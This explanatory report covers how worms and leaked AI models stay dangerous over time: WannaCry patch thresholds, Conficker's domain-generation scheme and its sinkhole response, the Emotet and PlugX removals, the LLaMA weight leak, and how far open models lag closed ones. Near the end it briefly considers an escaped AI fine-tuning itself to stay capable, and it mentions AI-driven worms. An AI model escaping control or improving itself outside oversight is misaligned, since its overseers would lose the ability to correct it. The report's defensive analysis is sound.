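The calculation assumes that an infected machine is equally likely to try to infect any other machine, which isn't true of real networks. Imagine a hundred organisations of equal size, of which ninety have patched everything and ten have patched nothing. Only 10% of machines are vulnerable, so by the calculation the worm should die out. But if it mostly spreads within organisations, each infected machine in those ten will still infect five others, and the worm will spread through every network it gets into. WannaCry behaved somewhat like this.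 It used a weakness in file sharing within organisations, and the National Audit Office found that those with large Windows networks were among the worst affected.

The calculation also assumes that patched machines are safe, but NotPetya used stolen logins to get into them. If stolen logins open a share c of the patched machines, the worm can infect a share v + c(1 − v) of all machines. If v, the unpatched share, is 10% and c is 20%, the worm can infect 28% of machines, and each infected machine infects 1.4 others. Even if everyone installed the patch, each infected machine would infect one other, so the outbreak would persist. A worm that devised its own attacks could also get into patched machines, which would raise c.

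R is uncertain and depends on how many machines the worm tries and how long each infected machine stays in service. If R is 50, owners must patch more than 98% of machines. Patching a machine also doesn't necessarily remove a worm already on it, as happened with the Conficker worm years earlier. And the threshold is irrelevant to an attacker who targets one vulnerable hospital and breaks in directly.

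### How fast organisations patch

Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* summarises, examined more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. It looked at flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) list of flaws that attackers have used. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before. The median time to patch a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43.

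Qualys, a security company that supplied data for the study, tracked cases, each being one flaw on one system. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million cases, looked likely to stay open indefinitely. If every machine had the flaw to begin with and R were 5, each infected machine would still infect 1.75 others at day 28, so a worm would keep growing. It would shrink only once fewer than 20% of cases were open.

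Qualys sells software that automates this work, so it has an interest in concluding that people can't patch fast enough. But its figures suggest the problem is the volume of work, not laziness. The typical case closed nine days after detection. Although organisations closed more cases than ever, the number of cases linked to CISA's list had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years.

The credit-rating company Moody's found even slower patching, with a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The medians of 9, 43 and 87 days probably differ because they measure different things. Fixing one machine after a scan has found the flaw is much quicker than fixing every machine in an organisation, and Moody's seems to start counting when the flaw becomes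 public. By its measure, more than half of exploited flaws would still be unpatched on day 59, when WannaCry arrived.

Machines whose owners are slow to patch them can remain exposed for years. In May 2019, two years after WannaCry, the security company ESET cited scans that found almost a million machines offering SMBv1 to the public internet. Some of those machines will have had the patch, so this figure is an upper limit on how many were open to EternalBlue from the internet. It doesn't include vulnerable machines inside private networks.

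Attackers still try to exploit old flaws. In the first week of September 2026, decoy machines recorded attempts to use flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation. The security company VulnCheck identified 495 flaws as newly exploited in the first half of 2026. For 55 of them, or 11%, the first evidence of an attack came four years or more after the flaw was published (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026).

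### How fast attackers move

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measures the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. WannaCry came a similar 59 days after Microsoft's update. By 2024 the average had fallen to minus one day. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

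Patching still helps, even though the average time from patch to first exploitation is negative. That average is misleading because one flaw that spies have used secretly for months can offset many that criminals take up only after the patch. EternalBlue's own figure would be strongly negative, since the NSA used it for years before Microsoft fixed it, yet nearly all the public damage came after the fix and was avoidable.

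VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that 23% of the 495 flaws it covered showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day they were published, down from 29% in 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. So attackers are getting faster, but defenders still have time to patch most flaws before the first known attack.

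Defenders have less time to patch the most serious flaws. The security company Rapid7 studied 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity in the third quarter of 2026. It found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation, with 71% of exploitation starting within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers could exploit 34 of the 43 flaws without a login or any action by a user. EternalBlue had the same property, which is the one that matters most for worms.

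The closest modern equivalent to the Shadow Brokers' leak is the publication of working attack code, which researchers often release so that defenders can test their systems. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found attackers exploited 91% of flaws with public code within 48 hours, and in the fastest case within 35 minutes. The 91% presumably covers only flaws that somebody attacked, since much published code never gets used. Even so, 48 hours is much shorter than the 28 days between the EternalBlue leak and WannaCry.

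Governments have responded by shortening their deadlines. In June 2026 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to install the most urgent patches within as little as three days, and warned that AI might further reduce the time between a patch's release and its exploitation. Three days is ambitious compared with a median of 43 or 87 days, but attackers with public exploit code may still strike before the patch is installed.

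### Good practice against AI-assisted attacks

AI also increases the amount of patching by finding flaws that people had missed. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November 2026 that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Earlier in the year, Garrity had similarly found that attackers were known to have used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same proportion as for flaws in general.

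Three weeks after Horne's speech, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used AI agents built on software designed to test defences. These agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness. The agency concluded that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC cautioned that future ones might be stealthier.

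This is good evidence that patching still works against the AI tools criminals were using in autumn 2026, but weaker evidence about more capable systems. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models, the most capable in existence, "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

Good practice could prevent many more attacks than it does. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected could have kept it out by installing a free update or managing its firewall better, and had 59 days to do so.

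## Conficker: a worm that kept running after its authors had gone

A patch closes the hole a worm uses to enter a computer, but it doesn't remove a worm that is already inside. Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, shows how long such infections can last. Its authors made their last known change to it in April 2009, and by then an international group of volunteers had cut most copies off from them. More than five years later, nearly a million machines were still running it, and few other programs have run for so long on so many computers with nobody in control.

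### Patched but still infected

Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 23 October 2008, and the first version of the worm, Conficker A, appeared 29 days later. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that researchers monitoring a block of internet addresses for attacks normally saw about 3,000 infected computers an hour trying to get in. By nine on the morning after the worm appeared, they saw 115,000 an hour. In January 2009 about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch. By the threshold calculation for EternalBlue, that is enough to sustain any worm with an R of four or more.

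Conficker made itself hard to remove by turning off Windows' automatic updates, disabling security software and blocking the websites of companies that offered a fix. In January 2009, Microsoft updated its free malware removal tool to cover Conficker, but it distributed the tool through the same automatic updates that the worm had turned off.

Installing the patch did not remove the worm. Someone had to stop the copy running in memory and then delete the file, and the Honeynet Project, a group of volunteer security researchers, heard from organisations whose cleaned machines had been reinfected after a restart. Conficker B, released on 29 December, could also spread through USB drives and by guessing weak passwords, so even a patched machine could catch it. People who saved their files to a USB drive before cleaning a computer often reinfected it when they plugged the drive back in. A later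 version closed the Windows flaw on machines it had infected but left a back door for itself.

### 250 addresses a day

Conficker's authors wanted a botnet, a network of infected computers they could control remotely. Earlier botnets typically fetched instructions from a few dozen fixed web addresses, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 addresses every day. According to SRI International, a research institute that analyzed the code, the worm fed the current date and time into a formula that produced random-looking names. Every copy produced the same list, and the authors could calculate it in advance, so they needed to register only one of the names and put their instructions there. Conficker A went through its list every three hours, so the instructions would reach most infected machines within a day.

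Once researchers had worked out the formula, they could calculate the lists too. They began registering the domain names before the worm's authors could, and pointed them at sinkholes, servers that record which machines try to connect. But the defenders had to register every name on each day's list, because the authors needed only one. Support Intelligence, a small security company, was at one point registering 500 names a day at its own expense. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) put the cost of this approach at thousands of dollars a day for the foreseeable future.

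In late 2008 the security company FireEye had already used the same method against a spam botnet called Srizbi. It kept the botnet's authors from getting the addresses for about two weeks, until it could no longer afford them. The authors then regained control of the botnet.

This time the organisations that run the address system joined in. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names worldwide, waived its fees. The companies that run endings such as .com and .org agreed to block the names, and the Chinese authorities did the same for .cn. These organisations, Microsoft, security companies and academics formed the Conficker Working Group. When the group went public on 12 February 2009, it had already registered every address that Conficker would generate over the next ten days.

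Controlling the addresses let the group block orders from the worm's authors and count the machines that called in, but the group couldn't order those machines to delete the worm. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) explains that Conficker accepted new code only if it carried a valid digital signature, which requires a secret key that presumably only the authors had.

### The authors answer with 50,000

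The worm's authors were evidently watching the group, because within days of its announcement they released a version that could receive updates without contacting any of the addresses. Conficker C followed about two weeks later. From 1 April, it was due to generate 50,000 addresses a day across some 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .fr), most of them run by individual countries.

| | Conficker A | Conficker B | Conficker C |
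|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses generated each day | 250 | 250 | 50,000 |
| Top-level domains | 5 | 8 | About 110 |
| Addresses each machine tried | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Machines that one address could reach in a day | All that were online | All that were online | About 1% |

The last row shows how much reach the authors gave up per registered address. Each machine with Conficker C tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so if it chose them at random, a single registered address would reach about one machine in a hundred that day. But a hundred addresses would be cheap to register and would reach 63% of the machines (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The defenders still had to block all 50,000 to be safe.

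ICANN had less than three weeks to persuade more than a hundred national registries to help. Some said they needed a court order before they could block a name, and one accused ICANN of threatening it, but the vast majority cooperated. The group also had to check for names that already belonged to somebody. One of the addresses for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, whose website might have crashed if millions of infected computers had tried to connect.

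The group mistakenly left two addresses unregistered, on 10 and 17 March, and the worm's authors used the gaps to upgrade more machines to Conficker C. In all, nearly a million computers received the upgrade. The first of April passed without incident, although newspapers and television had predicted disaster. A week later the authors sent out another version through Conficker C's peer-to-peer system, in which infected machines pass updates directly to one another, so blocking web addresses did not stop it. The update installed a program that displayed false virus warnings and sold a fake cure, which close to a million people bought for $50 to $100.

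That was the authors' last known use of Conficker. The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group, and almost all agreed that the group had kept the authors from using the botnet for a major attack. But they were judging their own work, and the authors may have had other reasons to stop, such as the publicity. Some members acknowledged this, and thought a truly determined author would have found another gap. There is better evidence that the authors were cut off from the botnet than there is for why they went silent. By December 2009, Conficker C was down to between 300,000 and 400,000 internet addresses, while versions A and B, which had no peer-to-peer system, accounted for about six million.

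Piscitello, who worked on the response at ICANN, concluded that blocking addresses does not scale, because the worm's authors can always generate more. The group also had to block every address for versions A and B every day for as long as infected machines remained, and some national registries soon said they would stop helping with version C.

In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that the worm was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. Without its authors, Conficker could not acquire new methods, but its existing ones still worked on any machine that nobody had secured.

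### Counting the machines that remained

The Working Group regarded clean-up as its biggest failure. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured how slowly infected machines were cleaned up. Conficker suited such a study because its authors had abandoned it, so changes in the number of infections mostly reflected what owners and defenders did, rather than new attacks. The sinkhole logs were also unusually complete. The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, had logs from February 2009 to September 2014 and concentrated on 62 countries.

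The logs record internet addresses rather than individual computers. A home connection in Germany typically got a new address every 24 hours, while one in the Netherlands could keep the same address for months. Counting a week's worth of addresses would have made Germany look far more infected than it was. Asghari and colleagues instead counted the different addresses seen in each hour and averaged those counts. This misses machines that didn't contact a sinkhole during that hour, but it gives the right rate of decline if the missing share stays about the same. They then divided each country's average by its number of broadband subscribers. They left out India, where many customers of the same internet provider share an address, and discarded sudden dips caused by sinkhole failures.

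In most countries infections rose, levelled off and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. The researchers described the fall as

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

where H is the number of infected machines at the peak, t_P is the week of the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The curves fitted well in all 62 countries. The peaks clustered around the end of 2010, more than two years after the patch, and the median country had about one infection for every thousand broadband subscribers at its peak.

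The median γ was 0.009, which means the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. It fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, the number halves roughly every 18 months and takes almost ten years to fall to a hundredth of its peak.

### What the clean-up programmes achieved

Several governments and industry groups set up national centres to speed up the cleanup. Germany's, for example, identified infected customers, notified them through their internet providers and offered free removal tools and a telephone helpline. Asghari and colleagues compared countries that had leading programmes, including Australia, Japan and South Korea, with the rest, and found no visible effect on how fast infections grew, how high they peaked or how quickly they fell. For the rate of decline, the p-value was 0.54, meaning chance alone would produce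 a difference at least that large about half the time.

The programmes targeted ordinary internet providers, whose networks held most of the infected machines. People involved in the German and Dutch programmes said they had passed the Conficker data on to the providers. The providers may have done little with it, since helping customers costs money and nobody was controlling the worm any more. Two North American providers that did contact their customers reported that some ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected.

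Ignoring a worm because its authors have gone is risky, since a machine that still has Conficker after years is probably open to other malware too. Asghari and colleagues compared their Conficker logs with those of GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, and found that 15% of the IP addresses with GameoverZeus also appeared in the Conficker logs over the same six weeks. The overlap was 6% when counted day by day, which reduces the error from changing addresses. Both figures are high for two infections that each affected only a small percentage of broadband subscribers.

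Only a handful of countries had national programmes, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. The German centre opened in 2010, and its staff said that much of the country's response to Conficker had come earlier. Finland had been notifying owners of infected machines since 2005 and had consistently low infection rates. This may be because such work reduces infections over many years, or merely because Finland is a rich country with well-maintained computers.

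Wealth and software piracy explained much of how badly a country was hit. The researchers compared the peak number of infections per user of Windows XP or Vista, the main versions that Conficker could infect, with an index of each country's digital development and its rate of software piracy. Together, the two factors accounted for 78% of the variation. Other things being equal, peaks were 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy as in those with low piracy, and 2.2 times as high in countries with low digital development as in those with high development. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable their copy. These figures cover only the height of the peak and don't explain why some countries cleaned up faster than others.

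### Waiting for old computers to die

Some of the decline must have come from people throwing out old computers or moving to Windows 7, which Conficker could not infect. Asghari and colleagues compared the worm's decline with the falling market share of Windows XP and Vista between 2011 and 2013, but found only a weak correlation across countries (0.26). In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than those versions of Windows did.

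If infected computers had been replaced at the normal rate, Conficker would have declined at least as fast as it did without any clean-up. The researchers inferred that people with infected machines were less likely than average to upgrade. Continued spreading could also have slowed the decline, since each new infection cancels out a removal. The comparison is rough, because Windows XP's market share falls when people buy additional computers, even if they keep the old ones. It's therefore hard to say how much of the 37% came from replacement, but a large contribution from organised clean-up looks unlikely.

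Conficker was still spreading in 2017, when the security company Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million infections, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*.

### Malware that deleted itself on police orders

Police have since come closer to a true recall by making malware remove itself from other people's computers. Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and grew into a large botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected machines. According to the US Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, investigators identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021.

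Emotet regularly downloaded updates from its operators' servers. In January 2021 police in several countries gained access to those servers and replaced the update with their own file. Infected machines downloaded it and then contacted a police server instead of the criminals'. The file also included a timer that uninstalled Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's own clock (SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* describes this final step). Germany's federal police had wanted the three months before then to gather evidence and identify victims, so that the victims could clean their systems fully.

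That fuller cleaning was necessary because the police file did not remove any other malware that Emotet had installed. Deleting Emotet from victims' computers also could not stop someone who still had the program from sending it out again.

The second case, PlugX, resembled Conficker more closely because its operators had lost control of it. This version of the spying program, which the Justice Department attributes to hackers paid by the Chinese government, spread around the world by copying itself onto USB drives. Its copies took orders from a server at a fixed internet address, which had fallen out of use. Aimé and Meslay, researchers at the French security company Sekoia, took over that address for seven dollars in September 2023 and soon saw between 90,000 and 100,000 infected addresses contact it every day (*Unplugging PlugX*, 2024).

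PlugX did not require its commands to be signed, and it had a built-in command to delete itself. The server could clean any infected computer by sending the same short reply. Anyone else could have bought the server's address for seven dollars and used it to take over the machines for a new attack.

Getting permission to delete the worm was the hard part. French police led the operation, and Sekoia built a website where each country could choose which of its networks to clean. Of 34 countries that asked for data on their infections, 22 expressed interest in deleting the worm and ten went ahead, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. Those ten sent the command to 5,539 internet addresses. In the United States, the FBI tested the command and then obtained nine successive warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. The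 Justice Department reported deleting PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks.

Together that makes fewer than 10,000 computers, about a tenth of the number of addresses Sekoia had seen in a day, although addresses and computers don't match exactly. The command also left the worm on infected USB drives. Aimé and Meslay had written a program that would clean a drive as well, but it worked only if the drive was plugged in at the time, and it meant running new code and moving files on strangers' computers. The campaign mostly used the simpler command.

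The authorities could remove Emotet and PlugX this way because both still ran commands from a channel that the authorities could take over. Defenders also controlled Conficker's channel, but the worm ran only commands signed with its authors' key.

Some botnets have no central channel to take over, and an AI-driven worm might not have one either. Mozi, which infects routers and other household devices, passes its files and orders from one infected device to the next. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its authors or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that removed it and shut down its network activity. Nearly two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day, roughly as many as other researchers had counted in 2019 and 2022. The surviving copies were still spreading through the same old flaws on unpatched devices.

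## The leaked LLaMA weights: a model overtaken by newer ones

A leaked AI model can fall out of use even if nobody revokes, patches or deletes anything. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, spread across public file-sharing networks. Less than five months later Meta gave away a better model, and by 2026 anyone could download models much more capable than either. People then had little reason to look for the leaked files, although the files could still do everything they could before.

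### The leak and the takedowns

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. Its four sizes ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model's weights. About a week later, a user of the web forum 4chan posted a link to the whole package on BitTorrent, a system in which people download files from one another's computers. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, users soon also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta's approval process may not have been much of a barrier, since The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cites Reddit users who said the company granted access without asking many questions.

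Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", as Boughedda reported, and asked hosting sites to remove the copies. Meta (2023) sent one such notice to GitHub on 20 March, more than two weeks after the leak. GitHub applied it to a project and every copy users had made of it, 403 repositories in all. Like other takedowns, this probably deterred only casual users.

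The cost of hardware was probably a bigger obstacle at first. The Decoder judged the largest versions out of reach for ordinary hobbyists. But users quickly found ways to run the models on less powerful hardware. One got the 65-billion-parameter version working on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro.

### From ahead of GPT-3 to far behind

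*Runaway LLaMA* reports that LLaMA outperformed GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020, on all 20 tasks in a comparison, and Google's unreleased PaLM on 18 of them. But GPT-3 was no longer the best model available, and OpenAI released GPT-4 just 18 days after Meta announced LLaMA.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about eight points on this index.

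| Model | Released | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | Leaked | 109.3 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 126.0 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | Open | 113.1 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Open | 111.4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | Open | 129.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | 158.2 |

By April 2026 the best open model on this list was 42 points ahead of LLaMA, about five times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But LLaMA was already a poor choice by the autumn of 2023. Mistral 7B scored about the same as LLaMA-65B with roughly a ninth of the parameters, so it needed far less memory and computing power and could run on a much cheaper machine.

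Llama 2 had already removed most of the reasons to look for the leaked copy. Meta allowed commercial use, so a company could build it into a product without breaking the licence, and users no longer had to trust a file from 4chan. Llama 2 also scored higher than its predecessor at each of the three sizes that Meta released. The leaked LLaMA-33B may still have been the best option for people whose machines could run a 33-billion-parameter model but not a 70-billion one, because Meta held back the middle size of Llama 2. It scored 106.6 against 105.3 for Llama 2-13B, a difference within the index's margin of error. Mistral 7B ended that advantage two months later.

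Meta's release of Llama 2 made the leak less important by giving everyone a better model, including people who wanted to misuse one. The stakes of that release were fairly low because Llama 2 was well behind the leading models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared it with GPT-3.5 Turbo on four benchmarks from the period, scoring each result relative to the best of its era. Llama 2-70B averaged 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7.

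### What a leaked model loses and what it keeps

As the alternatives to a model improve, its relative value (how useful it is compared with them) falls, but its absolute capability (what it can do) stays the same.

Suppose thieves steal a model with a skill of 10 at breaking into computers, and that breaking into a clinic's server takes a skill of 8. The best model in the world also has a skill of 10 at first, but the highest skill available doubles every year. A second clinic with the same kind of server installs better defences in year 2, which take a skill of 15 to defeat.

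| Year | Stolen model's skill | Best model's skill | Can the stolen model beat the best one? | Can it break into the first clinic? | Can it break into the second clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Even | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | 10 | 80 | No | Yes | No |

From year 1, the stolen model loses every contest with the best model. By year 3 it has an eighth of that model's skill, and few people would choose it. But the first clinic is still as vulnerable to it as on the day of the theft. The second clinic is safe from the stolen model only because it improved its defences. If models with a skill of 40 are free to download by then, the second clinic is still vulnerable to those, so in practice defenders have to keep up with the best model attackers can get.

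A leaked model therefore loses more of its value when its usefulness depends on outperforming rivals. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) discusses cases at both extremes. In financial trading, a firm profits by being slightly faster or more accurate than its rivals, so a leaked trading model could become worthless as soon as those rivals had a better one. By contrast, software could already recognise more than 99% of handwritten digits in the early 2000s. A leaked copy of that software would still be nearly as useful today, because newer models have almost no room to improve on it.

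Some harmful tasks also need little capability. In 2023 the software engineer Alfredo Ortega turned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which he said he had obtained legitimately, into a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, and users got it to produce hate speech. A model 40 points higher on Epoch AI's index would presumably write more fluent hate speech, but the old one was good enough to do harm. Hacking is much more of a contest between attackers and defenders, but even there attackers don't always need the newest model. The AI-driven worm that researchers tested in 2026 ran on an older open-weight model.

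### Cheaper training for everyone

Obsolescence happens because developers keep making better models, and part of the reason is that training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h turns money into computing operations, and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a turns those operations into performance, and improves as researchers find more efficient training methods. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

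These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. The developers that spend the most on computing therefore get a new capability first, followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals. By the time an individual can train a model with that capability, the leading developers have built something more advanced.

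We can roughly estimate how long this might take. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates, ranging from six to eight months, of how long better methods take to halve the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed standard. Pilz and colleagues cite a figure for hardware, that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If methods halve the computation every eight months and hardware halves its price every two years, the cost of training a model to the same standard halves four times in two years, or once every six months on average.

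GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If the cost of training an equivalent model falls 100-fold about every 3.3 years, a company with $1 million could train one after about 3.3 years, and an individual with $10,000 could after about 6.6 years. But a developer that still had $100 million to spend after 3.3 years could train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

In reality, the leaders' advantage may be larger. Pilz and colleagues point out that the leaders raise their spending faster than others, employ many of the best researchers and increasingly keep their methods secret. A performance ceiling, however, gives smaller developers a chance to catch up.

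People who obtain a model's published or stolen weights can use the model without paying to train it. A leak gives them a head start, which lasts until they could have trained an equivalent model or downloaded one for free. With LLaMA, the head start lasted months, because Meta and others soon released models that were at least as good.

The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has also fallen, by a factor of five to ten each year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). Someone with an old leaked model benefits from cheaper chips but misses the many savings that come from new models, such as Mistral 7B, that do the same work with less computation.

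### How far open models lag

A leaked frontier model would lose its head start when open-weight models caught up, so the usual lag between closed and open models roughly indicates how long that would take. Epoch AI estimated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by finding how far back it had to go before the best closed model at the time was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months. This method counts open models as having caught up when the scores are close. If an open model has to score higher than the closed one, the average rises to six months.

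The gap in scores over the same period was eight points. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an eight-point gap equals about seven months of progress. The true lag may be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and leading companies don't release all their best models.

Other evaluations give similar results. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from a US government testing centre, found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

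In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a cyber lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as of October 2026. The two institutes use different tests, so the gap hasn't necessarily widened since July.

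Many open models are too large for a home computer. But Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

The wait for open models to catch up can be much longer than average. If GPT-4's weights had leaked in March 2023, they would have been far more valuable than LLaMA's. Open models passed GPT-4's original score on Epoch AI's index only around July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1-405B. For about 16 months, a thief would have had a better model than any the public could download.

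### Improving a model after it leaks

In the clinic example, the stolen model's skill stayed at 10. But people who have a model's weights can train it further. Doing this with a relatively small set of new examples is called fine-tuning. Soon after LLaMA's release, Stanford researchers fine-tuned it to follow instructions and named the result Alpaca. They withheld the new weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta, but people with the leaked copy could fine-tune it and share the results without consulting Meta.

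Fine-tuning can make a model much more capable. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Four months later DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released a version fine-tuned on the outputs of its own stronger model, R1. That version scored 62%, according to Epoch AI's data. So the outputs of newer models that make an old one obsolete can also be used to improve it.

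R1 is an example, since DeepSeek made it by further training its earlier V3 model. Epoch AI estimates that this added less than a tenth to the total computation, yet R1 scored 139.9 on Epoch's index, compared with 133.1 for V3. That gain is equal to about six months of progress at the frontier.

Z.ai improved GLM-5.2 in the same way. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that GLM-5.3 "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that every gain came from later training. That base model was already large, with 700 billion parameters according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it postponed releasing the weights.

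Developers like DeepSeek and Z.ai have skills and computers that a typical thief lacks, but AI can now do some of the work of improving a model. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can fine-tune four other language models, which are then scored on seven benchmarks. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 34.3%, slightly above the 34.1% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8. Someone with a leaked model could therefore download a free model like GLM-5.2 to help improve the leaked one. Whether an escaped AI would fall behind newer models depends partly on whether it could improve itself in this way.

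Some gains need no training. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a short prompt, recommended by Z.ai, on how to format answers. A better harness can also help by giving the model tools or letting it work for longer. CAISI tends to report lower scores than other evaluators on a common programming benchmark, probably because the instructions, the harness and the amount of text the model may generate differ.

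Letting a model work longer has its limits. In one of AISI's tests, models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out such a long plan. AISI also hadn't tried hard to improve the open models' performance, so someone who did might get further with them.

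Improvements of this size wouldn't have made LLaMA competitive again. Even a seven-point gain from fine-tuning, like DeepSeek's, would have closed only a sixth of the gap with Kimi K2.6. But a harmful task may require only a certain level of skill. If fine-tuning raised the stolen model's skill from 10 to 16, the model would still be far outclassed by year 3, but it could break into the second clinic again.

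### Time to prepare defences

The lag between closed and open models may be useful even if it lasts only a few months. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix security flaws before attackers can download something equally capable. Pilz and colleagues make a similar argument about the "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. They want leading developers to test for such capabilities and tell governments what they find, so that this time isn't wasted.

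The argument is most convincing for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it. It is weaker where attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an AI that predicts protein structures. Even a very capable one might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

Even for software, the lag helps only if people use it to patch their systems. The lag of four to seven months is longer than organisations typically take to patch a known flaw. But some machines stay unpatched for years, as happened after WannaCry, and a longer lag would not help them.

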